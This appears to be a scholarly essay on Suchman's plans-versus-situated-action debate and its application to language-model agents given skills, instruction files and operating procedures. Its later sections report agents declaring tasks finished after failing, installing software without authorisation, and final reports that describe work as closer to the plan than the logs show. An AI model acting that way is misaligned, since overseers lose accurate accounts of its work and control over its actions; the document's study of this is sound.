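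Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a theory of human behaviour. He agreed that no formal scheme could capture everything people do when they talk, but he thought a limited one could still help them work together. He gave his grandfather's business as an example. His grandfather paid for goods with money from his pocket and put his customers' money back into it, until the business grew and he needed systematic records for himself and the tax authorities. People in a company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers cannot settle every ambiguity through personal acquaintance, so they need a shared structure. For Winograd the question was "not whether to impose standardized regimes, but how to do so appropriately".

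He conceded to Suchman that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, that the people who live with a representation have to help make it, and that it is dangerous to think any representation captures everything that matters to them. In his experience, systems of this kind had succeeded much more often in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturing division than in structuring how researchers interacted at a telecommunications laboratory.

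Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that her dispute was over who defines the categories, and for whom. She thought Winograd and Flores had taken a mainly managerial view of an organisation's problems and presented it as universal. Even if a system regulated work effectively, she would still want to know whose interests the resulting order served. She acknowledged that she had not studied The Coordinator in use and had based her criticism on two texts, from 1986 and 1988.

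Winograd makes the stronger case when he argues that large organisations need shared categories. The accounting office Suchman studied depended on them. K could identify the missing page only because the invoice, the packing slips and the receiving list described the same order in comparable terms. Winograd's bookkeeping analogy is less convincing when applied to conversation. Recording a payment of $156 does not change the amount, but someone who has to label a vague message as a promise may commit herself to more than she intended.

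Neither side had much evidence. Winograd gives no measurements for his comparison, and he was assessing systems based on his own ideas. The print shop case gives some support to both sides. The Department had a legitimate reason to ask how the firm spent its money, but the operators had not chosen the PF2 categories they had to fit their work into.

### Procedures that work as scripts

Kjeld Schmidt, who like Suchman studied computer support for cooperative work, thought the field had generalized too far from the accounting office. In *Of maps and scripts* (1999), he points out that K and R were recovering from a breakdown. The procedure was for cases with the right documents, and Suchman did not examine how clerks used it in those cases. Her study therefore cannot show that procedures leave the course of routine work open. Schmidt adds that K and R relied heavily on the procedure even during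 this recovery. They knew payments were missing because they knew which records each item should have.

He is right that the study does not support such a general conclusion. But "breakdown" may exaggerate how unusual the case was. In the transcript, R asks whether the missing purchase order is in "that problem pile up there", and K takes a stack of papers down from a shelf. Problems were presumably fairly common if the office kept a pile for them, though Suchman does not report how many invoices ended up there.

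Schmidt also thinks that researchers can create a conflict between procedure and practice by reading the procedure more literally than anyone at work does. Louis Bucciarelli, who studied engineers designing solar panels, wrote that their milestone chart gave an illusion of definite beginnings and ends. Schmidt finds no evidence that the chart misled any of the engineers.

Schmidt agrees with Suchman that plans work like maps in the accounting office, but argues that other procedures work as *scripts*. At critical points, a script gives a particular person the next step, or a small set of permitted steps. People normally follow it without deliberating, unless they have a good reason not to.

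His simplest example is the checklist that pilots use before stages of a flight such as engine start, take-off and landing. The crew must complete every item once, often in a fixed order. The checklist's designers deliberately reduced the crew's discretion, as the planners of a rocket launch do with a countdown.

The *kanban* system, named after the Japanese word for card, coordinates many people at once. Each container of parts in a factory has a card attached. When a worker uses up the parts, the card goes back to the operator who makes them, and its arrival is an order to make another batch of the size printed on it. No one may make a part without a card. Whoever sets up the system works out the number of containers and the batch sizes beforehand, so operators can rely on the cards instead of calculating which of many parts to make next.

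At a company that Schmidt calls Repro Equipment, demand fluctuated more than a kanban system can handle. When workers used up a rarely needed part, its card would trigger an order for a new batch that might not be needed for months, which could delay urgent work. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might therefore keep the card in his back pocket for a while. Other workers ordered parts before a container was empty. When managers found out, they approved enthusiastically, and the chief executive said the company would have gone bust long ago without these workers.

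Schmidt argues that by holding back a card, the driver temporarily changed the system's settings rather than switching it off. The other cards circulated as before, and he restored the settings by putting his card back. His reason for holding it back was news from the order office, which an operator who saw only the cards would not have had.

A procedure can work as a script only if somebody can identify and model in advance how the activities depend on each other, which is the most demanding condition. The people who use it must also agree well enough on what it means and be answerable to others for following it. It should leave out details that do not matter or that people can settle better later. Situations will eventually arise that even a good script does not fit, and the same document can then serve as a map instead. For example, the accounting procedure may well be a script when an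 invoice has all its pages and a map when some are missing.

Scale matters too, as Schmidt shows with Foss Electric, a Danish maker of instruments for testing farm products. Its programmers had worked alone or in pairs until the company began a milk-testing instrument that needed eleven of them and about 200,000 lines of code. They lost track of the state of the project and almost abandoned their goals for the software. To recover, they devised a bug report form. Whoever found a fault filled one in, and three designers decided which module had probably caused the fault, how serious it was and when to fix it. The form then went to the designer responsible for that module, who knew from receiving it that the next step was his. Copies in a shared binder let everyone see which faults were outstanding.

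This case is also relevant to Suchman's question about who defines the categories. The programmers imposed the form on themselves because they could not cope without it, so binding procedures don't always come from managers or outside designers.

In *Workflow Systems*, Grinter (2000) found further examples in software that controls changes to code, which can specify who may edit or test a component and which stages it must pass through. At two companies she studied in 1994 and 1995, the software helped developers assemble their products, keep aware of each other's work and track problems, because it formalised and automated some of these activities. The rules had also become less strict with experience. In early systems, a developer who took out a file locked it, and colleagues had to wait. Later systems let two people change copies of the same file and merge the results. One of the companies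 sold the system that both were using, so its developers were hardly typical users.

### Planning as part of the work

Schmidt mostly treats changes to a script as responses to a situation the script does not fit. Bardram (1997), in *Plans as Situated Action*, treats planning as a more ordinary part of work. He draws on his experience of designing a computer system for collaboration in a hospital, and objects to treating planning and situated action as opposites. He argues that people make plans out of situated action and carry them out in particular situations, which he calls *situated planning*. He bases this account on activity theory, which emphasises the connection between a plan and the conditions for carrying it out.

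Suppose a hospital ward has booked a patient's scan for Tuesday morning, and the patient develops a fever on Monday night. A nurse and the radiology department agree on a new time. Their plan responds to that night's circumstances, but it then directs other people's work. The porter can collect the patient at the new time without knowing about the fever.

Suchman had already argued that people make and interpret plans within action, so Bardram's view extends hers more than it corrects it. If staff revise plans as a normal part of their job, software that lets them follow a schedule but requires an administrator to change it supports only part of their work. The kanban cards were better in this respect, because the driver could revise the production plan by putting a card in his back pocket.

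### Omitted work, workarounds and altered records

When a procedure becomes binding, people still have to do the work that it leaves out. Suchman explained in 1983 that if designers treat office work as the execution of steps, staff have to interpret and solve problems before they enter anything, because the system accepts only the finished result. Much the same happened at the northern print sites, where operators organised the work by the old methods and a colleague translated the results into a form that PF2 could accept.

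Suchman preferred systems that would help with the investigation. For K, such a system might have gathered every document connected with the order and let her compare them. Suchman thought that fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable.

*Colour, it's just a constant problem*, a later study of colour printing, notes that when a system fits the work badly, people may translate their work to fit it, work around it or ignore it completely. According to field reports that Suchman cites, users of The Coordinator adopted some of its features and ignored others. She suggests that the system may have succeeded where it did because people could adapt it, rather than because of the theory behind it. John Bowers, who co-wrote the print-shop study, had defended formal schemes on related grounds in 1992. According to Grinter, he argued that if work is as unpredictable as the critics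 say, people can perhaps use the schemes in unpredictable ways too.

A workaround can serve a rule's purpose or defeat it. The forklift driver broke the kanban rules to get urgent orders out, which was the system's purpose. The gang job saved operators time but made the Department's bills less accurate. To tell the difference, someone has to know what the rule is for and find out that people are breaking it. Repro's managers did find out. Otherwise, they would have seen only that urgent orders went out on time, and might have concluded that the kanban system could handle the fluctuations.

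Workarounds can also change what the records mean. For a gang job, PF2 divided the total materials equally, so jobs of two copies and two hundred copies would appear to have used the same amount. A job printed only on white paper could appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. An operator who took over a machine at lunchtime had to finish the job under her colleague's name, and the record then showed no lunch break. K and R's record was much less misleading. It would correctly show what the company had bought and paid for, which an auditor most needed to know, and would mislead only someone who wanted to learn how the clerks had worked.

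Mismatches of this sort are hard to detect from the records alone. PF2 could only record timed processes one after another, each under a single operator's name. Its database would therefore have matched its model of the work quite closely even on a day when three people shared every job, so the Department could not have used that match to check whether anyone had followed the procedure.

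## Written procedures given to language-model agents

At the print shop, PF2 represented each job and people did the printing. When a company gives a procedure to a language-model agent, software can both represent the work and do it. The company has to decide how much of the procedure to write as a program and how much to give the model as text. This choice affects what carries out the plan and what could detect that a situation does not fit it.

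### Three arrangements

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The shop's procedure is to find the order, check that the customer bought the item within the last 30 days, issue the refund and write to the customer.

The shop can have a program run these steps and call the model within them. The program gives the model the customer's email with an instruction to return the order number. The program then looks up the purchase date, issues the refund if the purchase was recent enough, and calls the model again to write the reply. This is a plan as program, even though a language model does part of the work. If the customer mentions that the parcel contained somebody else's medication, the model receives that sentence but is instructed only to return an order number. Unless the programmer gave the model a way to report problems, the program issues the refund and nobody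 at the shop learns about the medication.

The shop can instead give the model the four steps as text, along with the email and tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. No other program runs the steps, so the model can use the procedure as a resource for action. It could stop and alert staff about the medication, but it could also pay the refund without checking the date.

Finally, the shop can state only the goal, such as settling refund requests fairly, and leave the model to work out the steps. There is then no written procedure that could fail to fit the case. But the model can't apply the 30-day limit unless it finds the rule somewhere, and any plan it makes can also fail to fit the case.

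Real systems often mix these arrangements. The shop could give the model the procedure as text and still have its payment software reject any refund after 30 days.

### When a program runs the steps

In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) compared a bare goal with a procedure run by a program. Their program, ProcLLM, stores the steps as a *hierarchical task network*, a tree that breaks a large task into smaller ones until each can be carried out directly. Sacerdoti's NOAH used an early form of this idea.

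To book a trip, for example, ProcLLM has the model first understand the request, then choose a departing flight, a returning flight and somewhere to stay. The model works on one task at a time. It can read a file, write to one or request a check. A separate call to a model then compares the files with a written condition. One such condition is that the notes contain the number and cost of a flight that suits the customer's preferences. If the check succeeds, the program moves on to the next task. Otherwise it stays on the same task and adds the checker's comments to the model's input. A run lasts at most 100 cycles.

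NOAH relied on the apprentice to report that he had finished a step, whereas ProcLLM's checker examines the files. Neither the model nor the checker can change the order of the tasks, however. A task network can include preconditions, but Hsiao and colleagues specified none. If every return flight were full, the program would presumably keep the model on that task until the cycles ran out, even if the checker's comments described the problem correctly.

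The researchers tested four kinds of problem. The travel task used 43 requests for trips to a single city. In the recipe task, the model had to use two search functions to find a dish that can be made from a list of ingredients. The table gives the success rates for two models, Nemotron with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-oss with 120 billion. Each travel row counts only requests for which the model also got the earlier bookings right.

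| Task | 70b, goal only | 70b, network | 120b, goal only | 120b, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing flight | 2.3% | 53.5% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Both flights | 0% | 41.9% | 0% | 60.5% |
| Both flights and hotel | 0% | 11.6% | 0% | 39.5% |
| Recipe | 50% | 80% | 0% | 25% |

The other two problems were puzzles. One was to build a stack of a given height from up to nine blocks. With a hand-written network, the 120b model still succeeded about 70% of the time on the harder versions, compared with less than 5% when it had only the goal. Given the same network, a 20-billion-parameter model often did nearly as well as the 120b model, and it did much better than the 120b model without the network. The other puzzle was to move units around a map until they surrounded a target from three sides. When each group had ten units and each side needed six, the 20b model with a network again beat the 120b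 model without one.

With a written procedure, 20b and 70b models outperformed a much larger one, but the larger model's baseline was unusually weak. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss 120b did not take notes, so it often kept rereading the request and the problem description until it timed out. They reduced this in the block puzzle by adding note-taking to the stated goal. In the recipe task, the 70b model scored 50% without any network, so procedures did not account for most of its lead over the 120b baseline there.

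Hsiao and colleagues expected the networks to help because a model is more likely to complete a small task when its input contains only what that task needs. But failures still accumulate over a long procedure. In the travel task, GPT-oss with the network averaged about 73% success per booking. At that rate, a job with ten such bookings would succeed less than 5% of the time.

The study also did not test giving the model the network's steps as ordinary text. The networks contained useful information about how to do each task, and the program kept the model to one task at a time. The procedures helped, but the results do not show how much each of these contributed, so a program may not have been needed to run them.

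Even when a program fixes the order of the steps, the model has a lot of freedom within each one. In one run, the model wrote Python code that needed a library the computer didn't have, and it wrote code to install that library although it could have used another. Hsiao and colleagues warn that neither instructions nor a task network is enough to prevent unintended behaviour.

### Skill files

Many companies now give procedures to agents as *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, lets the model find available skills and open the ones that seem relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and other sources.

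Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Each task comes with skills that people wrote for that class of problem, and the researchers rejected skills that gave away the answer. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. A program then applied an *outcome check* to each run, testing the state it left behind and not the steps that led there.

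With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands went from 51.5% to 67.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 43.0% to 61.2%. As in the task-network study, a weaker model with a procedure could beat a stronger one without it. For example, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, probably because the models already knew more of what they needed for mathematics.

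The average almost certainly overstates how much a typical skill helps. The researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose good skills and matched them to the tasks in advance. *SkillCT* (2026), which proposes a way to assess skills without running them, reports that on an earlier benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, many public programming skills gave only limited gains, and unsuitable guidance could make agents less successful.

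In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills and 59.1% without, a difference of 2.8 points. When given records of earlier runs instead of skills, they succeeded 55.9% of the time. This six-point gap between skills and records has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.4, so it is probably real but could be small. The records included failed attempts and details that mattered only in those earlier runs. The lower success rate with records fits Suchman's view that a plan benefits from leaving things out, although the records also differed from the skills in other ways.

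When skills helped, the same study attributed the benefit to keeping the agent on a sensible course of action in 65.7% of cases and to supplying facts in only 4.5%. Li and colleagues reported somewhat different results. The skills that helped most in their tests contained working scripts with suitable settings, peculiarities of particular data sources, and the file formats that the tests would accept. An agent could hardly infer some of these details from the task. Both accounts may be right, since the two studies used different tasks and a script supplies both knowledge and a course of action.

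In SkillsBench, more instructions did not mean better results. Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. This seems to compare different skills on different tasks, and difficult tasks may attract longer documents. The result is still hard to reconcile with the hope that an author can make a procedure reliable by adding everything a reader might need.

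### Instruction files for programming

Programmers also write general instructions for agents that work on their code. They put these in a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness adds it to the model's input. The file may describe the project's layout, specify which tools to use and set style rules. Some harnesses add more instructions as the agent works. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Mistral Vibe supplies the instructions for a folder only when the model reads a file inside it.

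Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and added 300 tasks from an established benchmark. Four coding agents tried the tasks without an instruction file and with one written by a language model. They also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own file.

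Compared with working without a file, files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the established benchmark and by 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files increased the cost of the runs by 20% or more.

The agents used a package manager named uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv are more likely to need it, which explains part of this difference. But agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more of the code and used the project's own tools more than agents without one on the same tasks. The plan clearly changed what these agents did. The strongest claim about plans, that they do not control action at all, is therefore false of these agents, although Suchman made her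 claims about people.

The extra activity did not help the agents complete more tasks. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner, and GPT-5.1 mini often searched for and reread instructions that were already in its input. However, hidden tests check only whether the finished code works. Developers may write instruction files partly to make the code easy for colleagues to read, which the tests would not measure.

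Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri calculates that a study this small would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

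The study's analysis of individual failures is more useful. Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents mostly lacked programming skill, not information about the project. For example, one task required code to refresh an authentication token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

One project's file included a warning that the agent could not easily have known about otherwise: the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with the whole file in its input, and 1.7 times when it could look up the same content. The runs with the warning also took about a quarter less time. These results come from no more than five tasks and could be due to chance, but they illustrate how a plan can serve as a resource. The warning did not prescribe a sequence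 of steps, and the agent still had to choose which tests to run.

### Conditions that the instruction leaves out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundAct*, studied instructions that omit something the agent needs to consider. In their main example, an agent has to clear a workbench. It can lift a coffee mug, but a 50 kg cable spool exceeds its load limit, so it needs a partner. It also needs a cloth for a coffee stain. The instruction mentions none of this, so the agent has to work it out from a written description of the room and its contents.

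The benchmark contains 1,500 simulated scenes, and the researchers ran each of 15 models on 2,800 tasks three times. In the revised version of the paper, the models range from small ones with 3 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6. The abstract reports that agents succeed on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, and on 29–53% when feasibility depends on something it does not mention. The full results are less discouraging. These are the success rates for five of the models:

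| Model | Direct command | Told to cooperate | Must realise it needs a partner | Must find a tool | Tool and partner together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 84.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 82.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.7% | 56.0% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 28.6% |

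The range of 29–53% comes only from the last column. It is a poor measure of the effect of an omission because these tasks are harder in several ways at once. For example, the instruction to "cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television" mentions cooperation but not the need for a tool.

A fairer comparison is between tasks that tell the agents to work together and tasks that leave them to discover that one agent is not strong enough. Without the instruction to work together, GPT-4o lost 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 19, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.5. Qwen2.5-72B did better without the instruction, so the two sets of tasks must differ in other ways too. Still, the best of these models mostly found the missing precondition and dealt with it, at least when it was the only difficulty.

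Their weakest results on simple tasks came from instructions such as "move the heaviest cup", which name the relevant property but require the agent to compare objects. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 55.7% of these and GPT-4o on 77.8%. For at least one model, therefore, the main source of difficulty was not a condition left out of the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving models a complete description of the scene at the start, so the models did not need to explore. Qwen2.5-72B's success at finding tools rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, but its success at recognising that it needed a partner fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The researchers think irrelevant details obscured the weights that mattered. Suchman had argued that the hard part of writing down background knowledge was deciding what to include for a particular occasion. Here the extra facts were all true, but some of them made the model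 worse at recognising that it needed a partner.

Training on examples had a similar limit. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, carried out only 0.6% of direct commands before it was trained on demonstrations of successful runs, and 76.3% afterwards. But it recognised the need for a partner in only 5.5% of tasks, up from 1.5%.

An important limitation of GroundAct as a test of Suchman's argument is that its designers foresaw the situation that is new to the instruction's reader. The instruction leaves out the weight of the spool, but the simulation records it, along with the agent's load limit. Nothing in the simulation corresponds to the wet paint that a robot's designer never thought to represent. This limitation is hard to avoid in any test that a program scores, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as success. The results also compare models only with each other, so they cannot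 show whether people would have noticed more.

### Tests of operating procedures

Companies often want an agent to follow a *standard operating procedure*, a written procedure that staff must use for a particular kind of case. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a study by Amazon researchers, begins with a real example from a health centre. Step 4 of the centre's procedure for registering patients requires staff to verify insurance three to seven days before the appointment, and step 6 requires them to verify it again before check-in. The document does not explain how to verify insurance or why staff must do it twice. Nandi and colleagues think staff who know the work would find these steps less ambiguous than a language model would.

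They used a language model to write similar procedures for ten kinds of work, had people check the results, and produced about 1,800 tasks. They made some of the procedures more realistic by adding background information, loosely related advice and outdated alternatives. They also added tools that nearly duplicated existing ones. The two agent designs they tested completed 27% and 48% of the tasks. When an agent had many more tools than it needed, it chose a wrong one nearly every time. These figures date from June 2025 and are weak evidence of how more recent models perform.

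Early drafts of the procedures contained instructions such as to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology". When the researchers listed the data that each case would contain before the model wrote the procedures, its instructions were more precise and named the possible answers as never, former and current. The list made the procedures precise by fixing in advance what a case could contain. The researchers also checked that the logic of every case was unambiguous. Every case therefore has an answer that the procedure determines, and the benchmark tests whether an agent can reach that answer by working through a messy document.

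*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the narrower ability of agents to carry out checks that clearly apply. The agents worked as assistants for organisations such as a bank and a driver licensing office. Before booking a driving test, for example, an agent had to confirm that the customer was at least 16 and had passed the knowledge test. The agent read these rules as text, while a program applied the same rules in code to determine what the agent should have done.

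To pass, an agent had to break no rules, leave the database in the correct state and make every required check before acting. The last requirement is a *step check*, which measures whether the agent took the prescribed steps in the prescribed order. An agent that booked a test for an eligible customer without checking her age would pass an outcome check but fail the step check, because it had only guessed that she was eligible.

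GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 92% of the health-care tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Scores were lower when the rules were complicated or when a customer tried to talk the agent out of them. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test design is still valuable because it can catch a skipped step that an outcome check would miss.

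### Sorting the failures

When an agent fails at a task that has a written procedure, the procedure may have a gap or the agent may have made a mistake. To tell which, we can ask what a competent person would have done with the same procedure and information. If that person would have had to add to the procedure or depart from it, the failure is relevant to Suchman's argument.

In some cases a precondition is absent, as when the workbench agent cannot lift the spool alone and the instruction does not mention a partner. Wang and colleagues describe weaker models that tried to lift it anyway, received an error message, tried again and then declared the task finished. The instruction's omission explains the first attempt but not the second, because by then the model could see from the error message what was wrong. The robot whose designer had not thought of nails could likewise learn from the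 box's failure to move. The agent that tried to install a missing software library did notice the absent precondition, but it responded in a way its operators had not authorised.

In other cases the procedure does not cover the situation and does not state this limit. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents scored lower with skills than without them. The researchers read the records of these runs and found skills that called for a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have used, or sent it to a problem-solving program it could not debug. They attribute these failures to skills that gave one correct method without specifying when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) includes knowing when to act in its definition of a skill, which these skills lacked.

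The scores alone are weak evidence for this. Each task had 54 runs in each condition (18 combinations with three runs each), so the largest fall, 7.4 points, is a difference of only four runs. Some of the 13 falls may well be due to chance. The records are more convincing because they show how the skill led the agent to the poorer method.

There is less evidence about conflicting rules. In SkillsBench, tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for those with fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra skills may have given conflicting guidance, but the skills may also just have given the agent more to read. The two insurance checks at the health centre overlap but do not strictly contradict each other. A person could do both, or ask a colleague whether the second was still necessary.

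SOP-Bench includes outdated steps, but its overall scores do not isolate their effect. An outdated step looks the same as a current one, so an agent can discover the problem only if another document contradicts the step or the step produces an unexpected result. If the old method still runs but gives the wrong answer, neither the agent nor a program that runs the steps for it will have any sign of the error.

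An agent can also follow every step and miss the purpose. The coding agents followed their instruction files by running more tests and using the recommended tools, but did not solve significantly more of the problems. This is only a partial example, since the developers may have had other purposes. A clearer one would be a travel agent that follows its procedure by booking the cheapest flight, and leaves the customer at an airport three hours after the last train. Checking each step would reveal no error, and only someone who knew the purpose of the trip would notice the mistake.

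Cases where a model skips a step that applied belong in none of these groups. If an agent books a driving test without confirming the customer's age, although the rule is in its input and it has a tool for checking, the procedure left nothing relevant unspecified. The same is true if an agent reads two files in a loop until it times out, or understands a programming task but writes faulty code. These failures show that the agent is unreliable, but they are not evidence for Suchman's claim that instructions always depend on work they do not describe.

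Benchmark scores usually combine all of these failures. A 48% pass rate on SOP-Bench could come from an agent that overlooked clear instructions or from one that took ambiguous instructions in a reasonable but unintended way. The remedy depends on the cause. Enforcing the age check with a program would prevent the agent from skipping it, but if a program enforced an outdated step, the agent would lose the chance to notice that something was wrong.

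## What agents do with the plans they write themselves

A language-model agent often writes its own plan before it starts work, whether or not anyone has supplied a procedure. It acts, then writes a message about what it did. Suchman claimed that plans neither determine what people do nor adequately reconstruct it afterwards. Her claim is hard to test in people because nobody has a complete record of their actions, but the software that runs an agent logs every tool call.

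*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used such logs to test Suchman's claim on 5,851 sessions of real programming work.

### Three records of the same work

The sessions come from an early release of a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues built from the work of open-source developers who had chosen to install a logging tool (*SWE-chat*, 2026). In that release, 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions.

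A session can leave three records. The *stated plan* is what the agent wrote that it would do, either in prose or through a task-list tool. The *log* is the sequence of tool calls it made. The *report* is its final message to the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not compare prose with tool calls directly, so they reduced each record to a sequence of six action types:

| Type | What it covers |
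|---|---|
| READ | Inspecting files or searching |
| WRITE | Creating or editing files |
| EXECUTE | Running commands, tests or builds |
| NETWORK | Fetching something from another computer |
| ORCHESTRATE | Managing a task list or delegating to other agents |
| OTHER | Everything else |

A language model extracted steps from the prose plans and claims from the reports. The researchers then classified the steps and claims by their wording, and the tool calls by tool name and command. When they checked 50 passages by hand, they judged that 33 of the 171 plan steps the model had extracted were not in the text.

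*Divergence* measures how much of the plan is missing from the log. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with or without other items in between:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

Divergence is 0 when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 when none does.

Another measure shows whether the report resembles the plan more than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call it the repair index, but it has nothing to do with repair in a conversation, so we can call it the *drift index*:

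Drift = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

The index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report is closer to the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in some login code:

| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Look up the documentation online, read the login code, edit it, run the tests | NETWORK, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Opens two files, edits one, opens it again | READ, READ, WRITE, READ |
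| Report | "I fixed the login code and all the tests pass" | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The longest series that the plan and the log share is READ, WRITE. That is two of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both of the report's claims match the plan in order, but only WRITE matches the log, so drift is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the agent had reported only that it read the login code and edited it, both claims would match the plan and the log, and drift would be 0.

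### What the measures showed

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.357. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure as the share of planned action *types* that never appear in the log. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would not count as having abandoned a step.

Divergence from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read this as evidence that divergence did no harm. The interval rules out a large effect but is compatible with odds about a quarter lower or a third higher.

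They could calculate the drift index for 2,327 sessions. The median was exactly zero and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). Median drift was negative in sessions where agents had followed their plans exactly and positive in those where they had departed from them most.

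Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that an agent's report reflects what the agent did when it kept to its plan, but makes its actions sound closer to the plan than they were when it did not. This would be a measurable version of Suchman's point that accounts given afterwards keep what fits the plan and leave out the improvisation.

### How much of the correlation is built in

The result for agents that followed their plans exactly is much less informative than it looks. When divergence is zero, the whole plan is a subsequence of the log, so anything in the report that matches the plan in order also matches the log. The drift index therefore cannot be positive, whatever the agent writes in its report.

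As divergence increases, this limit rises. If divergence is *d*, the log fails to match *d* × (length of plan) of the planned steps. A report can't gain more matches than that by resembling the plan instead of the log, which gives the following limit:

Drift ≤ *d* × length of plan / length of report

The median plan had six steps, and the median report had four claims. If a session's plan and report have those lengths, drift cannot exceed 0.3 when divergence is 0.2, but it can reach its maximum of 1 once divergence passes two-thirds.

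A higher limit does not force drift to rise, since a report can always stay below it. But divergence and drift are both calculated from the log, so they can be correlated even when the report has no connection to the plan. Suppose every plan has one step and every report one claim, with the type of each chosen by a separate die roll. Half the logs contain two types of action and the other half contain five. Average drift is then −0.52 when divergence is 0 and −0.27 when it is 1. A log with few types of action is likely to miss both the planned step and the reported claim, which raises both divergence and drift.

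Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, and the relationship hardly changed. Controlling for length does not solve this problem, because two logs of equal length can contain different numbers of action types. The dice also cannot show how much of the real correlation arises in this way. The researchers could have estimated this by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and recalculating the correlation. Any correlation that remained would have come from the formulas and from habits common to all reports.

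The dice example does not explain everything, because its average drift stays below zero. In the real sessions with the highest divergence, most reports were closer to the plan than to the log, a result that neither the rising limit nor a narrow log has to produce.

The classification might still explain some of it. In one of the published examples, an agent searched test files by typing commands into a shell, and the log recorded these searches as EXECUTE. A plan to "search the tests" and a report of having searched them would probably both count as READ. If the log contained no other READ action, an agent that followed its plan and reported its work accurately would seem to have departed from the plan and then returned to it in the report. This could happen fairly often, since over 45% of the tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' collection were shell commands, mostly for handling files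 and versions of code.

Sorting actions into six types also hides many real departures from the plan. The median log had 59 actions, and a sequence that long will match most short plans by chance if it contains the right types.

The study also treats a whole session as one piece of work. Baumann and colleagues report about 229,000 user prompts in almost 18,000 sessions, or roughly 13 per session. Users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%, so some agents presumably dropped a step because the user told them to. The final message may also describe only the last request, which would help explain why the reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

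Whether developers later edit code is a weak sign of its quality, because they change working code for reasons of taste and leave bad code alone if they don't read it. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code with sessions in which it and a person both wrote code. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in the first kind of session and 56% in the second, although the committed code in the first kind had about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. The researchers warn that users may have kept more of the code because they checked it less closely.

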